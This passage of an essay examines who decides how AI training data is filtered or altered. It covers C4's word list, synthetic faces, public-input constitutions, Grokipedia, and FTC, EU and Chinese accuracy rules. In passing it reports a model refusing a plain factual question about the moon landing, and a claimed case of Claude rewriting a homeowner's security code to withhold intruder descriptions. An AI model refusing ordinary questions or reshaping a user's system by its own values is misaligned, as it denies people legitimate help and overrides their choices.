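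Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers also read 50 removed documents that mentioned the words "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

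The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers. A program guessed each document's dialect from its wording, so these figures describe dialects rather than the writers' race.

After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. The published figures imply that the share would have been about 0.11% without the word list, so most of the shortage came from the web itself, the other filters or the program's guesses.

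Few people would object to a web with less abuse in it. The problem was using particular words as a sign of abuse. Some Black speakers use a reclaimed slur among themselves without giving offence, while a hateful remark may contain no listed word. Filtering by the list therefore removed harmless text and kept some harmful text. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on the result to work less well for the groups whose text is missing, and advise against using such word lists on web text.

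### Synthetic people and diversity in name only

When a dataset has too few examples of people from some group, developers can generate more. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn that this can lead to "diversity-washing", which makes a dataset look representative without fixing what was wrong with it.

Microsoft's FaceSynthetics is a collection of 100,000 computer-generated faces. Microsoft built them from scans of 511 people and varied features such as hair, expression and clothing. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups, including Black women, had even fewer. If the program used every scan equally often, about 5,900 of the faces would come from those 30 men. Someone counting the faces would think they showed thousands of different Black men, but changing a person's hair and clothes doesn't reproduce the variety of real faces. Developers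 also have to decide which hairstyles and clothes go with which faces, and Microsoft published little about how it decided.

Whitney and Norman encountered a related problem when they used a commercial tool to generate faces for testing facial recognition. They set race to random, but the tool returned mostly white people because it had no variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. The dataset had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance.

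The people such a dataset is meant to represent may have no connection with it. A Black woman can't correct or withdraw a generated face, because it isn't a picture of her. The people whose scans the developers used are hard to trace. Whitney and Norman point out that the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data, and synthetic data makes it harder to establish whose data a model depends on. Carla Fissardi argues in *From Synthetic Data to the Reshaping of Approaches to Representation*, on the Blog of the APA, that companies gain a reputation for inclusiveness from such data while real people lose the power to represent themselves.

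Synthetic faces may still be useful. A facial recognition system that wrongly matches Black women to criminal suspects does them serious harm, and if generated faces reduced those errors, the women would benefit even though none of them appeared in the dataset. To find out whether errors fell, developers would have to test the system on photographs of real Black women who agreed to take part. Whitney and Norman also suggest that communities could create synthetic data about themselves, which would give them a say in how the data portrays them.

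### Can an ideal guide small corrections?

Defenders of altered data can accept most of these criticisms and still use an ideal as Anderson recommends. They would make a limited change, check how it affects people, and keep it only if it helps.

Suppose the firm thinks its interviewers have been rejecting qualified women. It trains a model on a reweighed copy of its records, lets the model decide one round of hiring, and follows the new employees for a year. If the interviewers were the problem, the additional women should do about as well as everyone else. If the college was the problem, some of these women will probably struggle, and the firm could offer training instead. Ten additional women are too few to rule out luck, so the firm would need several rounds or results from similar firms.

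A change to a dataset needs a test that it could fail. Reweighing aims to equalize selection rates, so finding that the model selects men and women at equal rates shows only that the method worked as designed. Fazelpour and Lipton object that researchers usually evaluate a fairness method by the model's statistics at one moment, and seldom study what happens to people after a company starts using the model.

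OpenAI made a limited correction to the DALL·E 2 training data and checked it by measuring the word frequencies again. A developer who wants data to reflect an ideal society could also make limited changes and measure the results. Before releasing C4, its creators could have found the problem with their word list by checking which dialects it removed.

This defence succeeds when developers have evidence about the cause of a problem, can observe the people affected and can reverse the change. A firm with one hiring model may meet those conditions. A company that alters a general collection of web text will find them much harder to meet, because it can't foresee every use and can't reverse the change once other developers have trained models on the collection. It would do better to alter a copy for a single product, where it can test the results.

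## Who has the standing to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or shapes others, which is separate from whether the decision is good. Suppose a company that builds a widely used language model adds synthetic stories to its training text until half of the engineers in that text are women. The company tests the new model and finds that it treats women more fairly and is no worse at anything else. A critic could accept these results and still ask what gave the company the right to choose this picture of society for everyone who uses the model.

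### Why a good choice may not be enough

Reasonable people disagree about what a good society looks like, which is the basis of the case against letting the company decide. A widely used model affects what all of them read and see, but they did not choose the people who select its data and cannot remove them. If the company builds its own ideal into the data, it settles a disputed question for people who never gave it that authority.

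In the best-known account of such disagreement, *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that free people will keep disagreeing about religion and morality even when they all reason carefully, because the evidence is complicated and their lives have been different. He concluded that a government should use its power only in line with basic principles that all citizens could reasonably be expected to accept. It should not enforce one group's ideal, even if that group is right.

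Rawls was writing about governments, which can imprison people, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to an AI company, which can't. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns (2018) extends the idea to organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, arguing that they should justify their systems with reasons that people of different moral and religious views could all accept. A bank might defend a scoring model by showing that it predicts repayment and treats people with the same finances alike, but not by saying that its founder's religion favours certain borrowers.

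This test rules out some reasons for altering data, but it often leaves more than one option. The hiring firm could defend changing its records to show equal hiring rates by appealing to equal opportunity, or leaving them unchanged by appealing to accuracy. People who disagree about which matters more can still recognise both as reasons.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) considers how people choose principles for AI. According to Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Gabriel holds that the task is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair", rather than discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. A fair process gives no party an arbitrary advantage, so people who dislike the result may still accept it, as the losers of an election usually do. But people also disagree about processes. They may dispute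 whether a model's users or everyone it affects should vote, and whether those it could harm most should count for more.

Rogers argued that using convenient text is also a choice, so companies that leave their data alone need a justification too. Reddit users' links determined what OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from, though nobody elected those users.

### The comparison with publishers and encyclopedias

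AI companies can reply that publishers have always chosen what to print without holding a vote. Requiring the editors of newspapers or printed encyclopedias to win public approval would threaten the freedom of the press. This is a good reply for many datasets. A researcher who releases a collection of stories set in a world without racial prejudice, and labels it as such, is doing only what novelists and publishers are free to do.

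It works less well for a system that reaches almost everyone, although size alone doesn't make a decision illegitimate. Wikipedia is very influential. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites an analysis that found about 25 million citations of Wikipedia in AI systems' answers. Its volunteer editors are unelected and mostly men. But anyone can see each change to an article, read the arguments about it and propose another change.

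Wikipedia banned its co-founder Larry Sanger in 2026 after he tried to recruit his followers to help change the site's rules on representing different viewpoints, religions and nationalities. Britta Gustafson, a Wikipedia editor for 25 years, wrote on Techdirt that his draft proposal was allowed but that the way he promoted it broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. Sanger's supporters could argue that insiders were protecting rules that suit them. Open procedures let people challenge a decision, but they don't ensure that the people who run them are representative.

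A newspaper's readers know that it has an editor. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story about an engineer and gets one about a woman can't tell whether that was a coincidence or whether the company altered the training data, trained the model further or added a hidden instruction. They can't object to the company's choice if they don't know it made one.

Readers who dislike a newspaper can buy a different one, but a job applicant can't choose which model scores her. Choosing between chatbots also matters less if their makers all start from the same few data collections. The comparison with publishers is therefore strongest for a documented dataset with many rivals, and weakest for an undocumented one used in a system people can't avoid.

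### Who decides now

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset intended to be fair. One complained that a few companies control the most important tools and that "they are given the freedom to define what is fair". Another said that a very small group of elite universities with close ties to industry had created most of the datasets that researchers use. A third said that Western views dominate research on fairness, even though race works differently in South Asia than in America.

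The curators often had little power themselves. One described "fighting" clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1% of customers if the product worked for the other 99%. Others felt forced to use categories they considered inadequate, such as the two genders usually found in medical records. Several wanted data from particular countries but could not find collectors there, or could not afford to pay them properly, which limited whom their datasets could represent.

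These impressions come from 30 people, most of them in North America and Europe, who had all chosen to work on fairness, so they can't show how common each problem is. They do suggest that a well-meaning curator often doesn't have the final say.

The people who label the data have even less say. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue that labellers mostly apply definitions set by managers and clients, and object to research that treats labellers' personal opinions as a main source of bias. They add that labellers who ignore instructions risk a ban from the platform that gives them work. Labellers they interviewed in Argentina earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour. One in Venezuela was a retired woman with a monthly pension worth $1. Someone who depends on this income has a strong reason not to tell a client that a category makes no sense.

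This evidence shows who sets the definitions, not that the labels are wrong. Clear instructions from a client can make labels more consistent, and some labellers would no doubt choose worse definitions. But a client can set good definitions without asking the people those definitions affect.

Miceli and her co-authors give an example from 2015, when Facebook required people to use their real names. Its algorithm classified the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as not real, and the company cancelled their accounts. Adding more Indigenous names to the training data might have corrected the algorithm, but Facebook would still have decided what counts as a real name and whether people needed one to use the site.

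Sometimes people make this kind of choice without intending to. Developers of language models often filter web text for "quality" before training. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favours pages that resemble sources such as Wikipedia and books. They applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not match other measures of quality such as factual reliability. One curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues had also seen quality filters remove African-American and Hispanic-American ways of writing.

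Somebody at OpenAI decided what good text looks like, and that decision favoured the writing of students in rich neighbourhoods, presumably without anyone intending it. Such a decision is hard to challenge because even the people who made it may not know its effects.

### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

Ngo reported the starkest case of one owner deciding what counts as correct data. In June 2025, Elon Musk planned to have xAI's chatbot Grok rewrite human knowledge and then to retrain Grok on the result, with his company deciding what was an error.

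According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, Musk asked for suggestions by inviting users of X, the social network he controls, to post "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". But he chose the question and put it to his own audience, and he was free to ignore the answers.

It is unclear whether xAI ever retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles, and it later grew to over 6 million. Grokipedia is a model's output, not itself a training dataset, but AI systems cite it. The analysis cited by DiResta and Robertson found about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

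Readers could suggest corrections, and Grok decided whether to accept them. In the first months a typical decision took about three minutes, but around 24 April 2026 the decisions stopped without an announcement. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages in the summer and found 13,002 suggestions still undecided, including reports that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public. The articles had apparently stopped changing too. The log of past decisions was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted corrections as rejected, even where the new text was still in the article.

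Updates later resumed, and Grok checked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk, according to Монахова's Russian news report *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. But for at least three months, people had no working way to get errors in their own entries corrected.

Grokipedia's quality is a separate matter from who controls it, because xAI would still control both the text and the appeals even if it corrected every error. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits it with finding facts in obscure parts of the internet. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes a finding by Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles rely on blacklisted sources, compared with 2% on Wikipedia. She adds that Grokipedia's first entry about her falsely accused her research team of censoring 22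 million tweets. A supporter of Musk could reply that he disputes the blacklist itself, but this doesn't excuse a false statement about what a team did.

In some ways Musk's plan was easier to challenge than an ordinary quality filter, because he announced it publicly and people who distrust him can use Wikipedia or another chatbot. A rival that quietly filters its training text may influence just as many answers without public argument. The worst failure of legitimacy came when Grokipedia silently stopped processing suggestions but kept accepting them.

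### Disclosure and competing datasets

Rogers proposes creating many documented datasets, which would end the concealment and might provide alternatives without requiring a vote. Governments could also require disclosure, though their power to define good data raises further problems.

Documentation is difficult in practice. Miceli and colleagues note that clients often treat how they produced their data as a company secret, and that labellers who fear losing their work are unlikely to write down their doubts. The researchers want documentation to cover who gave the instructions and how labellers matched items to categories. A list of the dataset's categories alone would not show, for example, that the labellers had wanted a different definition of "toxic" and the client had refused.

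Competition between datasets also favours those who can pay for large ones. A curator in Zhao and colleagues' study doubted that people would train models on fair datasets unless the datasets were very large, and others said that collecting diverse data ethically is far more expensive than scraping the web. Curators also struggled to find out who was using their datasets. A community might therefore publish an excellent dataset about itself and have no influence on the models its members encounter.

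### Letting a community label its own data

In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a more direct form of control. Wikipedia uses AI models to find edits that damage its articles, such as vandalism. The researchers built a tool that let Wikipedia's editors choose which edits to include in a dataset, label each one as damaging or not, and discuss their disagreements. The editors agreed on a main label for each edit, and the tool kept each person's own judgement as well.

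Twelve editors used a new labelling system for a week and labelled 757 edits. They also changed the label definitions and the rules for including edits, which clients or managers usually decide. To check the results, five other editors independently discussed 33 edits on which the new labels differed from those of an older system, where each editor worked alone. Their conclusions matched the new labels more often than the old ones.

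The new labels also changed which of two AI models looked better, so the choice of who supplies the right answers can affect which model seems worth using. The newer model's developers had tested it on whether editors had reversed an edit, and it beat the older model in almost all cases. But editors reverse edits for many reasons besides damage. The older model did better when both were tested on the community's labels. Given a random damaging edit and a random harmless one, it would rate the damaging one as riskier about 84% of the time, compared with about 79% for the newer model.

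The editors controlled the data used to test models but not the data used to train them. Test data can still influence training, because developers try to build models that score well on it. The participants did not have the authority to decide whether the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, replaced the older model.

The method was also used in favourable conditions, because Wikipedia's editors already had shared rules and were used to settling arguments in writing. Even so, only one person labelled 43% of the edits, and 12 volunteers can't speak for all editors, let alone readers. Web text in general has no comparable community. The people who wrote it, the people it describes and the people who use models trained on it are different groups, and many of these people don't know they belong to one.

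### Asking a sample of the public

Huang and her co-authors, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked a sample of Americans for rules on how a chatbot should behave. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a language model further after its main training on text. A written list of principles (the "constitution") determines which of two answers counts as better, and the training makes such answers more likely.

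The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a constitution alone could not meet, such as that the AI should be up to date with current events. This left 275 statements. A request for a say over what the model learned from was therefore also outside the exercise.

Simply choosing the most popular statements would have let a majority overrule everyone else. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the method for stating its values where the public can debate them, but objects that it is still "a kind of rule by the majority". Huang and colleagues tried to limit this. A program sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement got a score:

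consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

In effect, statements needed a score of at least 0.723 to enter the constitution. The table shows how this works for three invented statements if group A is twice as large as group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | Score | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular in both groups | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 | Yes |
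| Disputed in the smaller group | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | No |
| Opposed by a 5% minority found in both groups | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |

The score protects the smaller group against the larger one, since the second statement fails despite 83% support. It does not protect the scattered minority in the last row. If the 5% were disabled people and the statement affected only them, people with no stake in it would outvote them. In the actual experiment, the public showed more concern for disabled people than Anthropic had, and asked for answers accessible to them.

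About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the original training data. The two models performed almost equally on language and mathematics tests. The model with the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. It also explained why the moon landing was real when asked whether it was fake, while the other model refused to answer.

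These results suggest that a company can give the public more influence without making its model worse. But the researchers wrote the 21 statements that participants saw first, decided which submissions to remove and set the length of the constitution. The sample matched American adults in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. The sample also left out people who had never heard of generative AI, even though such systems may still affect them. Participants could not make Anthropic use their constitution in a product.

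In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants did not review the document itself, but they agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

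OpenAI then drafted changes and decided internally which to adopt. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), on the AI vendor site LLMBase, lists the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to let them tailor political content to particular people, although many participants wanted to allow this, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

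The refusal may well have been wise. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a message that looks harmless in a single conversation could be dangerous if a campaign sent millions of versions, each written for one voter. But OpenAI kept the power to decide. The public's view prevailed where OpenAI agreed with it, so this was a consultation rather than a shared decision, even if OpenAI had a good reason to overrule people.

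OpenAI acknowledges several of these weaknesses. Its staff chose the prompts, every participant had to read English, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The company also worries that a process with many automated steps may lack legitimacy because it is hard to follow.

Combining people's answers can also remove the disagreement that made the exercise necessary. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that does not scold. The full dataset includes both criteria, but a shorter version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, includes neither. Its criteria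 are that the model should challenge the stereotype and warn about the law. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

This dataset is for scoring models' answers, whereas OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for both training and evaluation. Public comments can therefore affect how OpenAI trains a model to behave, but participants had no say over the text from which the model first learned about society.

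People could vote on the rules for selecting documents instead of on billions of individual documents. They could decide, for example, whether a quality filter may favour text that resembles Wikipedia, or whether the share of women among engineers in synthetic stories should match labour statistics. To vote sensibly, they would need to see how models trained under each rule behave, and training several models costs much more than rewriting a constitution. Small groups with a lot to lose would need extra seats, because a random sample of 1,000 people might include only a few of their members. The company would also have to promise in advance to follow the result within stated limits, because otherwise it could adopt only the answers it likes and advertise them as the public's choice.

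## When governments define accurate data and output

Governments have some claim to decide what counts as correct data, because voters can remove an elected government but not the managers of an AI company. However, governments can also punish people who disagree with them, and they have a stake in what the public reads about them. The United States, the European Union and China have written rules on the accuracy of AI. The American rules mostly concern a system's output and what its maker tells users, the European rule concerns datasets, and the Chinese rules cover both output and datasets.

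### The American orders

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its central rule, quoted in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), stops federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Language models they buy must answer factual questions truthfully, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless users ask for the judgements or can easily see them.

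The order also names ideas that the administration objects to. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by those two American campaign groups and a third, EFF, quotes the list, which includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". The list can conflict with the demand for truth. Researchers have studied whether employers treat equally qualified Black and white applicants differently, and a truthful answer to that question has to report what they found, even if an official would call the subject systemic racism.

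Developers can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. But a system prompt doesn't show a buyer what the developer removed from the training text. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order in memorandum M-26-04. According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks regulation, contracts signed after the guidance must include the new terms, though agencies may treat national security systems differently. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, complains that agencies still can't inspect the datasets behind the models they buy.

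Even the campaign groups accept that a government may generally choose what it buys, but its choice could also affect the models everyone else uses. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) argues that strict rules in one large state can become national standards, because companies generally can't build fifty versions of the same model. In the same way, a company might sell the public the version it made for the federal government.

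Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, concerns AI models that companies sell to the general public. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". This wording implies that a model's output is truthful until someone alters it.

### The FTC's case against hidden steering

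The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed on 1 July, applies Section 5 of the FTC Act to AI. This old law forbids deceptive business practices. To show deception, the FTC needs a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

The FTC's argument starts from advertising. It holds that AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their products aim to give the best answer they can. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports some of its examples, such as Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI selling Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC adds that people often want accuracy without asking for it, and TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy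 Policy Statement* (2026) quotes its description of truth and accuracy as "implicit objectives" of many requests.

People therefore expect a company to try to make its system accurate, and the company misleads them if it secretly pursues a different goal. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". That comes close to altering data to fit an ideal, but the theory concerns what the user receives, so it would apply equally if the company had changed the training data, trained the model further or added a hidden instruction.

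The FTC's proposed policy statement does not target mistakes caused by technical limits. The company's motive makes no difference, a principle that Sayyed (2026) calls well settled in *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) lists ideology, public pressure and fear of liability under state law among the motives the FTC has in mind.

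A company can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints the requirement that the company make clear it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and lasting the notice must be.

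Disclosure would end the deception, but the output could still be inaccurate. A chatbot could prominently announce that it describes an equal society and still give false figures for the share of women among chief executives.

### Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of outside pressure is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", including disparate impact, where a practice puts a group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. PPC Land reports that xAI sued the state in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement. In May the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which creates disclosure duties and consumer rights for automated decisions from 1 January 2027. A violation can cost up to $20,000.

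The FTC thinks the new law "poses many of the same concerns" because an AI company could still be liable if a customer's use of its product led to discrimination. The company might quietly change accurate output to make the results more even. The agency calls this coercion by the state and argues that federal law overrides conflicting state law (FTC, 2026).

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) agrees with the FTC that national rules would be better than fifty sets of state rules, but says it knows of no state law that makes it impossible to obey both that law and federal law. A company could follow Colorado's law and tell its users so, although Arnold & Porter note that the FTC has not made clear whether this notice would be enough. The FTC has shown that a state law might tempt a company to deceive people, but it would have to show much more to prove that the law requires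 the company to do so.

### Objections to the proposal

Beaudet, writing for an industry group called the Digital Chamber, objects that the FTC treats reducing bias as potentially deceptive, and points out that developers have to train facial recognition further to make it work equally well on black and white faces. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), which represents people on low incomes, goes further and argues that removing bias makes AI systems more accurate, because models trained on discriminatory records reproduce the discrimination. That argument holds for sampling and measurement bias, but not for historical bias.

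NCLC also disputes the evidence that consumers trust AI. The FTC cites a study in which 91% of users of one company's system did not check its facts. But the study tracked only 11 of 24 careful behaviours and could not count users who tested code or showed a draft to a colleague outside the chat. In a 2026 poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time. ICLE adds that the major companies already warn users that answers may be wrong.

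Neither the poll nor the warnings fully answer the FTC. People can expect a chatbot to make mistakes, and be warned that it does, without suspecting that its maker has deliberately steered it away from the truth. But the FTC still lacks direct evidence of what consumers expect, and Public Knowledge and its co-signatories note that the agency demands better evidence from the companies it regulates.

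The same groups argue that a company has no unaltered model to return to, much as Rogers argues about datasets. A language model is unsuited to many useful tasks without further training, which relies on people's judgements of its answers. The groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but think that calling a language model's behaviour as a whole accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine accurate.

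The FTC therefore has a narrower but quite strong case. If a company advertises a chatbot as truthful and secretly trains it to give a false number of women chief executives, the FTC can check the answer against the record. It has no such record to determine whom a picture of "a CEO" should show or how a chatbot should describe a dispute over affirmative action.

The groups also object to an official making such decisions. They imagine an agency telling newspapers either to change their editorial practices or to print a prominent notice that they put ideology before accuracy. A later administration could use the same power against chatbots whose answers on climate science or vaccines it disliked. The groups would rather have companies disclose facts, such as their data sources, their system prompts and perhaps their test results. Unlike the FTC's notice, these disclosures would not force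 a company to describe its own values as the opposite of accuracy, and no official would have to decide which answer was accurate. R Street likewise opposes "algorithmic speech policing", and the Cato Institute urges restraint by the FTC, although both share the agency's worries about state laws.

The official record still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Vice President JD Vance took up the subject in a speech on 1 December, reported in Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He said that the makers of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, were very secular and progressive and would "embed their worldview into every search". His one example was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system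 so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. That would be the behaviour of a finished model, and it doesn't show how anyone chose the training data.

Vance also asked of these machines, "who do they answer to?" This is a fair question about legitimacy, and it applies as much to Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge as to his rivals' products. If they answer to the government, officials who have already listed the ideas they dislike would judge which outputs are distorted.

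### "Free of errors" in European law

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets standards for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or grade students. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the intended purpose. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, required data to be free of errors without that qualification, a standard few real datasets could have met.

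An error can be a copying mistake or a wrong judgement about who meets a developer's definition of a label such as "qualified". Records that show only historical bias contain neither kind of error.

The act addresses historical bias separately. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, especially where a system's output feeds into its later input, and take appropriate measures. These might include changing the data, but the article does not specify what the changed data should show.

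Suppose a vendor trains a model on a reweighed or relabelled version of the hiring firm's records and advertises that it finds the best-qualified applicants. The table shows how American and European rules would probably apply to the change.

| Reason for the 40-point gap | FTC proposal | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk picked unrepresentative files | The change helps the model do what the vendor advertised | The data should be representative, so the vendor should correct them |
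| Interviewers misjudged the women | The change helps the model do what the vendor advertised | The labels contain errors, so the vendor should correct them as far as possible |
| The college had admitted few women | The model serves another aim, which the vendor must disclose | The labels contain no error, but the vendor must check for unlawful discrimination |

Both rules depend on knowing which row applies. The firm's records can't show that, so without other evidence an official would have to assume it.

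Article 10 at least requires developers to state what they take their data to measure and represent. The vendor would have to write down its assumption that being hired is a sign of being qualified, and a regulator could then ask for evidence. The article also lets developers use sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. This allows some checks that would otherwise break privacy law.

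Much of the detail will come from technical standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an officially recognised standard. Committees of specialists, many of whom work for companies, may therefore do more than elected legislators to decide what "sufficiently representative" means.

Article 10 of the act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late. For uses such as hiring, the new date would be 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Commission also proposed letting more developers use sensitive data to correct bias.

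Article 10 does not cover the web text used to train a general-purpose chatbot unless someone builds the model into a high-risk system. The act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but does not require that content to be accurate.

### China's rules on training data

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the public to uphold the twelve official "core socialist values", which include patriotism, equality and the rule of law. The measures forbid content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system or undermines national unity. They also require companies to prevent discrimination, including when they select training data, and to take effective steps to make that data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft would have required companies to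 guarantee those qualities.

A national standard on the security of such services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Officials had set numerical thresholds for these duties in the technical document that preceded it in 2024. Before collecting text from a source, a company checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. After collection, staff examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. The list of risks they look for begins with violations of core socialist values and also includes discrimination.

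These percentages depend on what the inspectors count as a failure, so they may not measure quality. An accurate eyewitness account of the army killing protesters in Beijing in 1989 would almost certainly fail the political check, even though it would make a dataset more truthful. Of the three governments, China's is the most open about wanting data to fit a desired picture of society, and it defines that picture in far more detail than it defines accuracy.

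### State media in other countries' models

A government can also influence models it has no power to regulate. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman described research on this in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, a September 2026 essay for the British magazine *Prospect*. A team of American social scientists, he wrote, examined large collections of text used to train language models. Documents from Chinese state media were more than ten times as common as those from Chinese Wikipedia or from the encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu.

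The researchers also found that models repeated propaganda phrases more often than phrases from other sources, and gave answers about Chinese politics that favoured the government. American models, including ChatGPT and Claude, did this too. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It was noticeable in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and was also present in English.

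The models' favourable answers are stronger evidence of a problem than the tenfold figure. News outlets publish every day while an encyclopedia has a limited number of articles, so the figure alone does not show that state media take up too much of the data. FDD, which cites the same research, suggests that the material spreads so well because state outlets publish a great deal, charge nothing and share their articles with media in poorer countries.

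An unfiltered scrape may accurately record what people can read in Chinese, but it is a poor guide to what Chinese people think. Censorship has kept out much of what they would otherwise have written, which makes this another case of historical bias.

The FTC's theory works badly here. Under it, a developer that trains on the unaltered scrape has not steered its model, even though the answers favour a foreign government, while one that gives state media less weight has made a deliberate choice that it might have to explain to users. The second developer would also have to decide how much weight is right, and it has no data on what Chinese writers would have published without censorship.

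FDD supports the FTC's proposal but wants the agency to close this gap. It asks that companies keep records of their main data sources and tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. FDD argues that no one would have to judge whether the foreign material was true. Someone would still have to decide which governments are hostile and which outlets they control. These disclosures would work better for a chatbot that looks up and cites a web page than for one that learned the same claims in training, since developers can seldom trace an answer to particular training documents.

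### Who can challenge the government's definition

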